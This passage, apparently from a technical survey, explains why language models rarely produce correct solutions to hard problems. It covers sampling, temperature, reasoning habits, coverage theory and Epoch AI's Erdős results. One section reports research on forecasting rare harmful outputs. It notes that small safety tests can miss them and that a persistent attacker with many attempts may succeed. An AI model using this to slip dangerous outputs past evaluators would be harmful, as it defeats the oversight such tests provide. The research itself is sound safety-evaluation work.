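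If the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N, a model's success probability is exp(−cN^(−α)), where c and α are constants. If α = 0.5 and a 30-million-parameter model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a 300-million-parameter model succeeds about 2.6% of the time and a 2.4-billion-parameter model about 28%. On a test with one attempt at each of a hundred such problems, the smallest model would probably solve none, the next two or three, and the largest about 28. The improvement would look sudden, even though the formula is smooth.

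The derivation assumes that one wording of the answer accounts for nearly all of p, which is doubtful for long solutions. Some tasks also improved faster than the formula allows, though still smoothly. Hu and colleagues suggest that several separate circuits may contribute to the same task. So more precise measurement can remove the apparent jump without making every ability easy to predict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a later study that used simpler tasks as predictors and found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but still partly predictable.

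### Rare behaviour and safety tests

A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the small test how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful behaviour. Each prompt has its own probability of doing so, analogous to p for a problem. A thousand prompts are enough to observe the riskiest 0.1%, but forecasting the worst of 100,000 requires estimating the riskiest 0.001%.

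Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a linear function of that score among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to higher scores. For most experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model's token probabilities. This takes little compute and can measure probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling, but the probability of a single text can be much lower than the probability of harmful content in any wording.

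The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Estimates that are too low matter most because they make a model look safer than it is.

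Jones and colleagues describe the closest work to their own as that of Wu and Hilton (2024), who estimated how often a model would produce one particular token over randomly generated prompts. The model always produced its most likely token, so whether the target token appeared depended entirely on the prompt. In repeated sampling, the prompt stays the same and the rarity comes from randomly sampling the model's tokens. A safety test can miss either kind of rare event.

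If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a test with ten attempts will miss this 99% of the time. Someone who can make 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on whether that person can recognise the success. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, while someone looking for a working chemical recipe may have to try each one in a laboratory. Accidental harm doesn't require anyone to pick out the bad output. If each request has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful response, a billion requests would produce about a thousand of them.

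A test report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Ten failures can't establish that a model is unable to do something, and the limit of 26% holds only for attempts of the same kind. Kazdan and colleagues' method and the 3/n limit both assume that attempts are independent and have the same p. An attacker who learns from each failure and changes the prompt may succeed much more often than either would predict.

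### Erdős problems and the cost of an attempt

At the frontier, tests with thousands of attempts can be too expensive. The research institute Epoch AI runs models four times on each problem in one of its collections of unsolved mathematics, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a harder set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program can check the result.

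Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the software around the model. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
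|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could reliably solve the two problems it solved in the official run. Solving the other three depended more on luck, budget or both. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also disproved problem 1 during the official run, but the solution did not count because it cost $405. Their software had calculated costs using another model's lower prices, which let attempts run past $300. On a first inspection, they found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

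Of the 63 conjectures that Astra did not solve, Epoch AI attempted 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failures. A few failures are weak evidence about any one conjecture, since three are compatible with a success rate per attempt, p, as high as 63%. Together, the 172 failures suggest an average p below about 2%, although this estimate is somewhat too low because it covers only conjectures on which every attempt failed. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. At $300 each, 10,000 attempts at a single conjecture would cost $3 million.

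Unlike one of Brown and colleagues' samples, a single attempt here may also contain a long search, because Astra can work for many hours, run code, check partial proofs and change its approach. A solution that is rare in one short output could be common in 15-hour attempts. Astra is also RL-trained, and Epoch AI did not test its base model, so we can't tell from the results how rare these proofs were before reinforcement learning.

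By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Twelve conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's attempts were therefore solved within about two months. However, a list of solutions doesn't give a success rate unless it also includes the failed attempts and what they cost.

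## Why correct solutions to hard problems have low probability

A correct solution may appear only once in 10,000 attempts because it depends on many separate choices, because the model learned from people who seldom found it, or because the prompt doesn't clearly ask for a solution. The model may also favour a wrong approach or lack knowledge the problem requires. These causes need different remedies, and several can affect the same problem.

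### Many choices that must all go right

Suppose a solution requires 41 correct choices, and the model makes each one correctly with probability 0.8. It gets all of them right with probability 0.8⁴¹, or about 1 in 9,400. With probability 0.95 per choice, it gets all of them right about 1 time in 8. A model can therefore be good at every choice and still almost never solve the problem, and a modest improvement at each choice can make a rare solution common.

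A solution usually has far fewer choices than tokens, because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain of them. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 choice between two options. The most predictable tokens were word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The least predictable were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The paper calls these uncertain tokens forks.

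Wang and colleagues also ran RLVR using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each update. Qwen3-32B then reached 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when trained on all tokens. For Qwen3-8B the two scores were nearly equal, and training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. In Qwen3-14B, over 86% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after RLVR, so training mostly didn't change which positions were forks. Training on forks also seemed to help Llama-3.1-8B, but they find that result less convincing because the model's scores were so low.

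High entropy doesn't mean that a choice matters, since a model can be unsure whether to write "so" or "thus". A more direct measure is the chance of success given the text so far, s. Before each token, s is the average of its possible values after that token, weighted by the token's probabilities:

s(before) = Σ P(token) × s(after that token)

If the sampled token had probability 0.99, s can fall by at most one percentage point, because the other tokens contribute at most 0.01 to the average. In a successful attempt, the token can multiply s by at most 1/0.99. Only tokens with lower probability can change s by much.

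Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, estimated s by drawing 128 continuations from points along each solution. On AIME 2024, s rose sharply within a short stretch of text in between 36% and 62% of correct solutions from six models. They conclude that a few key steps account for most of the difficulty. It would be inaccurate to describe such solutions as 41 equally hard choices.

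Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked instead for sharp falls in the success rate, which they estimated from 64 continuations after each token, in seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. In failed attempts by Llama-3.1-8B at grade-school problems, new continuations from just before the first sharp fall succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it. For this model, 53% of the falls came at tokens other than the most probable one, although such tokens made up 5% of its output. Lower temperatures would make falls at less probable tokens less common.

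Ko and colleagues also report that 22% of the falls for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% for Qwen3-8B happen at tokens with a probability above 99%. By the formula above, these tokens can't lower s by more than one point, yet a fall had to be at least 18 points to count. These falls are probably noise, because with only 64 continuations per token, a search over hundreds of tokens will sometimes find a large fall by chance.

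Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that a wrong choice is final. Suppose instead that the model notices a wrong choice with probability d, goes back and chooses again. Its chance r of eventually getting that step right satisfies r = 0.8 + 0.2 × d × r, so

r = 0.8 / (1 − 0.2d)

If the model catches 80% of its wrong choices and retries them (d = 0.8), its accuracy per step, r, rises to about 0.952, and its chance of completing all 41 steps rises from 1 in 9,400 to about 1 in 7. This takes only about 49 choices on average instead of 41. But checking helps only if the model rejects wrong choices more often than correct ones. If it rejects both equally often, r stays at 0.8.

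In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B's chance of solving an AIME problem fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic. Of all attempts with at least one sharp fall, 32% still reached the right answer.

This matters for a common argument that language models must fail at long outputs because errors accumulate. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the output, only one output in 23,000 would survive 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate with two, one for k key tokens and a much lower one for the remaining n − k:

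P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

On this account, extra length does little harm unless it adds key tokens. But models can still get routine steps wrong in long, repetitive tasks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes these errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant earlier tokens, which can be imprecise when many of those tokens are similar. Its formula matched the observed error rates in several tasks, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm.

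### Learning from authors who rarely succeed

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If one in 10,000 people who attempt a problem solves it, a model that imitates them perfectly will also solve it once in 10,000 attempts.

Published solutions are mostly correct, but they usually leave out the search that led to them. One problem from the 1989 AIME asks for the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. It becomes easy with the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², which gives 869. A written solution can state the identity without the failed attempts that came before it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that they rarely showed the writer checking results or abandoning failed approaches.

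A model trained to imitate people can still do better than they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small transformers on records of online chess games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

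Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of several mistakes, each less than 20% of the time. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because that is the most common choice. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players. They also prove that in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player, because its expected result is the average of the players' results.

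Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in these players' moves in common positions.

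The same effect can make a long correct solution much more likely. If each of the 41 choices has two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct choice from 0.8 to 0.94, and the chance of getting all 41 right from 1 in 9,400 to 1 in 12. But this only works where the right choice is already the most likely one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that low temperature helps as long as the errors in the training data are uncorrelated. If most people make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that low temperature removes errors, but give no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert could not have found.

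### A prompt that leaves the task open

On the internet, a mathematics problem may be followed by a careful solution, a wrong answer on a forum or simply another problem. A base model can produce any of these, so its success probability is an average over kinds of text:

p = Σ P(kind of text) × P(success | kind of text)

Suppose one continuation in 1,000 is a careful solution, careful solutions succeed 10% of the time, and nothing else succeeds. Then p, the probability of a correct solution, is 1 in 10,000. A prompt that always led to a careful solution would raise p to 10% without changing the model.

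Researchers at the company Essential AI observed a similar effect in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They tested OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points during pretraining. Each model received a problem and a line of reasoning with a deliberate error in it, and had to continue to an answer. On grade-school mathematics, the researchers compared three endings for the faulty reasoning: nothing extra, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," followed a simple formula:

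accuracy = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is how often the model explicitly pointed out an error after "Wait,". A is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is how often it was right with no added words and without mentioning an error. When the model pointed out an error, it was about as accurate as when the prompt already included "I made a mistake". The models could often correct the reasoning, but whether they tried depended partly on a few words in the prompt.

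Some words limit what comes next more than others. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that, in two small reasoning models, "Wait" began a self-correction step over 90% of the time, while "Thus" led to a further deduction about as often as to a summary.

If correct solutions are rare because the prompt is open-ended, clearer instructions, worked examples or different opening words should help. Steering, which changes the model's internal states directly, should help too. But the "Wait," experiment used easy problems with planted errors, so it doesn't show how often a better prompt would make a very rare solution common.

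### A wrong approach as the favourite

In a hard problem, the most tempting approach is often wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 41 choices are as before, with a 0.8 chance of being right, but at the remaining one the model takes the right approach only 10% of the time. With two options at each choice, temperature has the following effect:

| Temperature | Each of the 40 ordinary choices | The choice with a wrong favourite | Whole solution |
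|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 1 in 930 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.00015 | 1 in 7,700 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 helps because the model makes fewer slips at the ordinary choices. Below some point, the model loses more by favouring the wrong approach than it gains by avoiding slips, and near zero it almost never solves the problem. Raising the temperature at every choice doesn't help either. At a temperature of 2, the model would take the right approach 25% of the time but would make so many slips elsewhere that it would succeed about once in 44 million attempts.

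Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the temperature only at forks. A moderate increase improved Qwen3-8B's AIME scores, while a decrease lowered them much more than a decrease at the other tokens did. This fits the idea that the most likely continuation at a fork is often not the best one.

The MATH results of Brown and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved nearly every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, but its most common answer was wrong on more than half of the problems.

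The token a model favours can make a correct solution less likely without looking like a mistake. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for pivotal tokens, where the chance of success changes sharply, and reports that these are often choices of a less promising path rather than actual errors. In Ko and colleagues' AIME example, too, neither sharp fall in the chance of success came at the miscalculated number. Someone checking a failed solution line by line for errors could therefore miss the point where success became unlikely.

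The most likely answer can also change during an attempt. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks which final answer is most likely at each point in a model's reasoning. In some failed attempts, the right answer was the most likely until further reasoning made another answer more likely. In some successful ones, the right answer was not the most likely even at the end, so the attempt succeeded only because sampling happened to select it.

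When a model's most likely approach is wrong, asking for several different approaches may help more than sampling the same one many times. Reinforcement learning can also make that wrong approach more likely, as it has in chess experiments.

### Missing knowledge and missing habits

If a model lacks a fact or method that a problem requires, it can reach the right answer only by guessing. Bachmann and colleagues looked for correct solutions in which the chance of success stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. These were almost always guesses, and in some the model wrote that it was guessing. On AIME 2024, these solutions made up 20% of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% from Qwen2.5-7B, but none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. Guesses like these substantially inflated pass@k for the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025. The remedy is to supply the missing fact or method through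 the prompt or further training, because drawing more samples only produces more lucky guesses.

Sometimes a model has the facts it needs but rarely uses them well. Gandhi and colleagues studied this with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similar, low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

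Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failed approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. During training, Qwen's accuracy improved as it checked results and abandoned failed approaches more often. Llama hardly developed any of the four habits.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen, and it did equally well when the example solutions displayed the habits but were all wrong. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

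They obtained a similar result with more varied data. A larger Qwen model rewrote web documents on mathematics as questions, reasoning and answers, and they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text before reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the documents contained the habits, but improved little when they contained almost none.

These experiments are good evidence that habits can limit what reinforcement learning achieves. They are weaker evidence about the effect of missing facts, since Countdown requires little beyond basic arithmetic. If a math problem requires an unfamiliar theorem, backtracking may only lead the model from one failed approach to another. The examples with wrong answers also contained useful reasoning from a stronger model, so Llama was not learning only from its own attempts.

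The habits can begin to appear during pretraining. The Essential AI researchers tested 40 partly trained OLMo-2 models on six tasks, giving 240 combinations of model and task. The models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the combinations, and from an error in their own earlier reasoning at least once in 154. This standard is easy to meet because each task had many questions and any correct final answer counted, even if the output never mentioned the error. The trend is more informative, since with more pretraining the outputs pointed out errors more often and the models recovered from more of the planted ones.

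Models found it harder to correct their own errors, partly because the researchers used only questions that every saved copy of a given size had failed. On grade-school problems, the rate at which models pointed out their own errors correlated strongly with the logarithm of pretraining compute (0.75), but their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.26). So models seem to learn to write that something is wrong well before they can reliably fix it.

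Teaching a model to reflect more also lengthens its outputs, so it can make fewer attempts within a fixed total number of tokens. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared fine-tuning on solutions with one to six reflections each, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Training on more reflections gave higher accuracy, but going from one to six added an average of 5,636 tokens of reflection to each output.

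### Telling the causes apart

The easiest test is to read a few dozen failed attempts. If many of them drift off topic or give an answer without any work, the prompt may be the problem, and changing it should raise p quickly. If the attempts are serious but fail in many different ways, lowering the temperature should help. If most of them make the same mistake, lowering the temperature will probably make things worse. Errors that a model has learned from people can fit either of these last two patterns, depending on whether people make different mistakes or the same one.

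Drawing new continuations from different points in a single successful attempt can show where the chance of success rises. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance has to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 over the attempt, a total of 9.2 nats on a logarithmic scale. If the solution takes 41 choices, each made correctly with probability 0.8, the chance rises in 41 steps of about 0.22 nats. If the model takes the right approach only once in 1,000 attempts, that one choice accounts for 6.9 of the 9.2 nats. If the prompt is unclear, much of the rise should come in the first few words, as the model starts writing a proper solution. If the attempt succeeds through a lucky guess, the rise comes at the answer.

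This can take a lot of computation. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours to test 1,610 solutions with 64 continuations per token. Where the chance of success is still around 1 in 10,000, all 64 continuations would almost certainly fail. The search in *Phi-4 Technical Report* saves computation by repeatedly dividing a solution and further examining only the parts where the chance of success changes, but it can miss a rise and a fall within one part that cancel out.

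When all of a model's attempts fail, researchers can look for what it is missing by giving it the beginning of a correct solution. Bachmann and colleagues gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and found that as little as the first 20% let them solve problems they had failed before. In such cases, the weaker model could finish the solution but was missing something in the part it received. The test doesn't show whether it would ever have found that part by itself, and a long excerpt may give away the answer. If the model still fails after receiving the key idea, it may lack other knowledge or still have too many choices to get right.

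A low chance of success throughout an attempt is harder to interpret. Ko and colleagues examined 30 failed attempts by Llama-3.2-1B at AIME problems and found no sharp falls in the chance of success, because it never reached 5%. They take this to mean that the problems were beyond the model. But the same pattern would appear if the model could solve the problem but strongly favoured a wrong approach. If the right approach has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of success is already tiny before the model chooses, so choosing wrongly can hardly lower it. Giving the model the right approach and letting it continue would distinguish the two cases.

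## Why pretraining still leaves probability on them

Although the causes in the previous section make correct solutions rare, a model can still find one once in 10,000 attempts, while sampling random tokens practically never would. The pretraining loss is part of the reason. If a model gives probability q to a text in the training data, its loss on that text is −ln q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

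Suppose that one in 10,000 answers to a question in the training data uses an unusual method. Counting only the choice of method, a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a loss of 9.2 nats on each such answer. Cutting the probability to one in a billion raises that loss to 20.7 nats. Averaged over all answers, this adds about 0.00115 nats, while making the other methods slightly more likely subtracts only 0.0001 nats. The loss is lowest when the model uses the method as often as it appears in the data. But the difference is so small that a model with limited training could easily fail to learn that frequency.

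### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how well pretraining preserves the responses in its data. Let D(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and Q(y | x) its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P( D(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N )

where x and y come from the data. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a lower value is better.

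The profile matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a pass/fail verifier, the success rate of best-of-N is pass@N. Chen and colleagues replace D with a target distribution, such as one that always answers correctly. Cov_M is then the share of the target's responses that the model makes at least M times less likely than the target does. If Cov_M is at most half, best-of-N with 2M ln(1/ε) samples gets within Cov_M + ε of the target's average reward. For M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9,200 samples.

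They also prove that, conversely, for any N there is a reward function for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. Under this reward function, a response is correct only if the target is at least 2N times as likely as the model to produce it. N samples from the model then contain a correct response at most half as often as one sample from the target. This is a worst case, since a real verifier also accepts other wordings and methods, and a model with a poor profile can still succeed through those.

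### Why the average loss is a poor guide

Developers usually track pretraining by cross-entropy, the average loss on text from the data. It equals the KL divergence of the model from the data plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. KL divergence is the average of ln(D/Q), while the coverage profile is the probability that ln(D/Q) is at least ln N. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different coverage profiles.

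Suppose the data contain exactly one solution to each problem. Model A gives every solution a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. Model B gives nine-tenths of the solutions a probability of 1 and the remaining tenth a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Both have a KL divergence of 2 nats. With one attempt per problem, A solves 13.5% of the problems and B solves 90%. With fifty attempts, A solves over 99.9% and B still solves 90%, as it would with 10,000 attempts.

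A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL(D ‖ Q) / ln(N/e)

To see why, let r = D/Q. The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, and its average over the data is at most the KL divergence because the average of 1/r is at most 1. When r ≥ N, the quantity is greater than ln N − 1 = ln(N/e). The share of responses with r ≥ N therefore can't exceed the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e), which is 24% for models A and B when N = 10,000.

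The bound becomes useless for long responses because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. If the average token contributes 0.01 nats, a 1,000-token response contributes 10 nats, and the bound at N = 10,000 is above 100%. Bringing it down to 10% would take about 10⁴⁴ samples. The KL divergence can really grow with length. Chen and colleagues describe a one-parameter class of models in which, for any method of choosing the model, there is a data distribution that gives a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the length and n is the number of training examples. The bound also falls only as 1/ln N, much more slowly than the failure rates fell in tests by Brown and colleagues.

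Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a process that has only two outcomes, 0 and 1. If the probability of 1 is 0.001 and a model learns its frequency from a thousand observations, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a 1. The model then gives 1 a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the process produces 1 only 0.1% of the time, so Cov_N is 0.001 for every N from 2 upwards. With many more observations, the estimated frequency of 1 is almost certain to be at least half the true one, so the model gives each outcome at least half its true probability.

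However, if 1 in this example stands for a rare, correct solution to a hard problem, the model will never produce it, despite its nearly perfect profile. A good profile means that the model misses only a small share of the data's responses, but that share may include the solutions that matter most.

### Why coverage improves faster than the loss

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues gives an upper limit on the coverage profile of the model that best fits n training examples. The limit has two terms. The first shrinks as n grows and as ln N grows, so it is half as large at N = 10,000 as at N = 100. The second allows for responses about which the training examples gave no information, like the missing 1. It also shrinks as n grows, but for simple classes of models it hardly improves with N. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the responses or on how unlikely the model makes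 the ones it misses, whereas the KL divergence can depend heavily on both. Chen and colleagues therefore write that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, meaning that a model can cover new text well while its loss on that text is still high.

The proof compares the model with the true data distribution. Suppose a model gives a fifth of the training responses at most 1/10,000 of their true probability. Its log-likelihood on each of these is at least 9.2 nats lower than the true distribution's, which averages to at least 1.84 nats per example over the whole training set. To make up for this, it would have to give the other examples far more probability than the true distribution does. It can't do that for many examples, because its probabilities must sum to one. The true distribution would fit the training set better, so this model could not be the best fit. The argument works just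 as well if the model gives those responses a trillionth of their true probability, even though this greatly increases the KL divergence.

For a richer class of models, the limit depends on how much the possible next tokens differ at each position, summed over the response. Tokens that the preceding text nearly determines add little to this sum. Wang and colleagues found that about half of a reasoning model's tokens are like this, so a long solution may be much easier to cover than its length suggests.

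Developers approximate the best fit by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small batch of text. Chen and colleagues prove that, in models where only the last layer learns, plain gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length. On some prompts the adjustments grow with length and force a small step size, which makes learning too slow on other prompts. Limiting the size of each adjustment removes the problem. They suspect that Adam, a widely used training method, has a similar benefit, but they haven't proved it.

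### An experiment with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small GPT-2-style transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed a graph's connections, a start and a goal. Eight layers of four nodes lay between the start and the goal, and most of the nodes were dead ends. In two layers, two nodes led onward, so each graph had four valid paths. The training data contained only one of them. In 90% of the graphs, this path followed a rule based on odd and even node numbers, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The rule for each graph could be calculated from the prompt, but the models could not learn that calculation.

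KL divergence kept falling during fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse. It was best when the model did about equally well on both groups of graphs. After that, the model reduced its loss by favouring the more common rule. Chen and colleagues compared saved copies of the model and found that, for large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did.

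A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A model that can't tell the groups apart and gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, and the right path always gets half the probability it should. If the model matches the 90–10 split, its KL divergence falls to 0.33 nats. But the less common path then gets only a tenth of the probability it should in the graphs where it is right, so Cov_5 rises from 0 to 10%. With five attempts per graph, the first model finds the right path in 97% of graphs and the second in 94%.

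The copy with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best starting point for repeated sampling or reinforcement learning. For ordinary text, nobody can compute the coverage profile directly, because the true probabilities in the data are unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. They compare each saved copy with every other one and count the held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the copy whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this gave a better pass@N than choosing the copy with the lowest KL divergence. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites this line of work in arguing that researchers should measure the wider distribution of a base model's outputs, not only its first attempts.

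Another experiment varied the length, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 middle layers. Of these graphs, 94% had a single valid path, 5% followed a rule too hard for the models to learn, and 1% had 16 valid paths, one of which was picked at random for the data. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile stayed the same. On the hard graphs, half the layers offered a choice of two nodes, so a model that guesses gives the right path a probability 16, 256 or 4,096 times too low, depending on the length. This adds to the KL divergence. But hard graphs are rare, so it can raise the coverage profile by at most 5 percentage points, and coverage still looks good, as it did with the missing 1.

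### When the data contain few solutions or none

The theorem compares a model with its training data, so it is useful only if the data already contain good responses. Chen and colleagues give the example of data with a 10% chance of a correct response. If the model's Cov_{N/10} is ε, best-of-N fails at most about 10ε of the time. If the data are correct only once in 10,000 times, the bound becomes 10,000ε, which is informative only if the model misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the data's responses. The theorem is good evidence that models keep common solutions, but much weaker evidence that they keep rare ones. The evidence that they often keep rare ones is mainly empirical, from work such as that of Brown and colleagues.

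The theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. No real network can do this for all human text. When the assumption fails, further training may make coverage worse, as it did in the graph experiment, where the transformers could not infer which rule applied. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can survive this mismatch if every mixture of two models in the class is also in the class, but this is not generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

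For a problem nobody has solved, the training data contain no solution, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A model might still solve it by combining known steps in a new way. If it usually got each step right, its chance of completing the solution could be small but observable, as with the 41 choices in the previous section. But it would have to get each step right after a sequence of steps nobody has written, and the theorem covers only prompts from the same distribution as the training data.

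Research suggests that composition, the ability to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, depends on what the model has seen. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) examines learners that swap one fragment of an input for another with the same function. If the examples show that 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 always lead to the same result, a learner can handle 3 + 4 where it has only seen 2 + 5. The training set determines which new inputs a learner can reach by such swaps, and anything further requires a different mechanism. The framework's predictions held across model designs and sizes. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) replaces this sharp boundary with a continuous measure of how well the training tasks cover the available parts. It studies small GPT-2-style models, then Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B.

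So known steps can make up for solutions missing from the training data, but probably only if those steps appear there in varied enough contexts. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures show that AI systems can go beyond published solutions, but they don't show how much pretraining contributed.

### What it costs to find a covered solution

Even when a model covers a solution, an algorithm still has to draw samples to find it. Foster and colleagues count these samples separately from the reward queries the algorithm makes. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the desired model to its probability under the starting model. If the coefficient is 10,000, then the coverage profile, computed with the desired model in place of the data, is zero for every N above 10,000. A single response that has far less probability under the starting model than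 under the desired one can make the coefficient huge but may barely change the profile.

In their simplified setting, each response has d numerical features, and the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, with unknown weights. With 20 features and no noise, about 20 suitably varied comparisons would be enough to work out all the weights and then tell which of any two responses is better. The number of rewards needed therefore grows with d, not with how rare good responses are.

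Knowing what a good response looks like is not enough to produce one, though. To prove their lower bound on samples, Foster and colleagues hide a single high-reward response among many others. An algorithm can guess the weights, shift the model towards the responses those weights favour, and sample from the result. This works only if the guess is very close, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with d. The algorithm can also keep sampling from the starting model, which takes about as many attempts as the coverage coefficient. The KL penalty limits that coefficient, since with penalty strength β and rewards between 0 and 1, the best model raises a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

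The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this minimum while using few rewards. It begins by drawing many pairs of responses from the starting model. It collects rewards for a pair only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. The selected pairs form the spanner, which stays small no matter how many pairs the algorithm draws.

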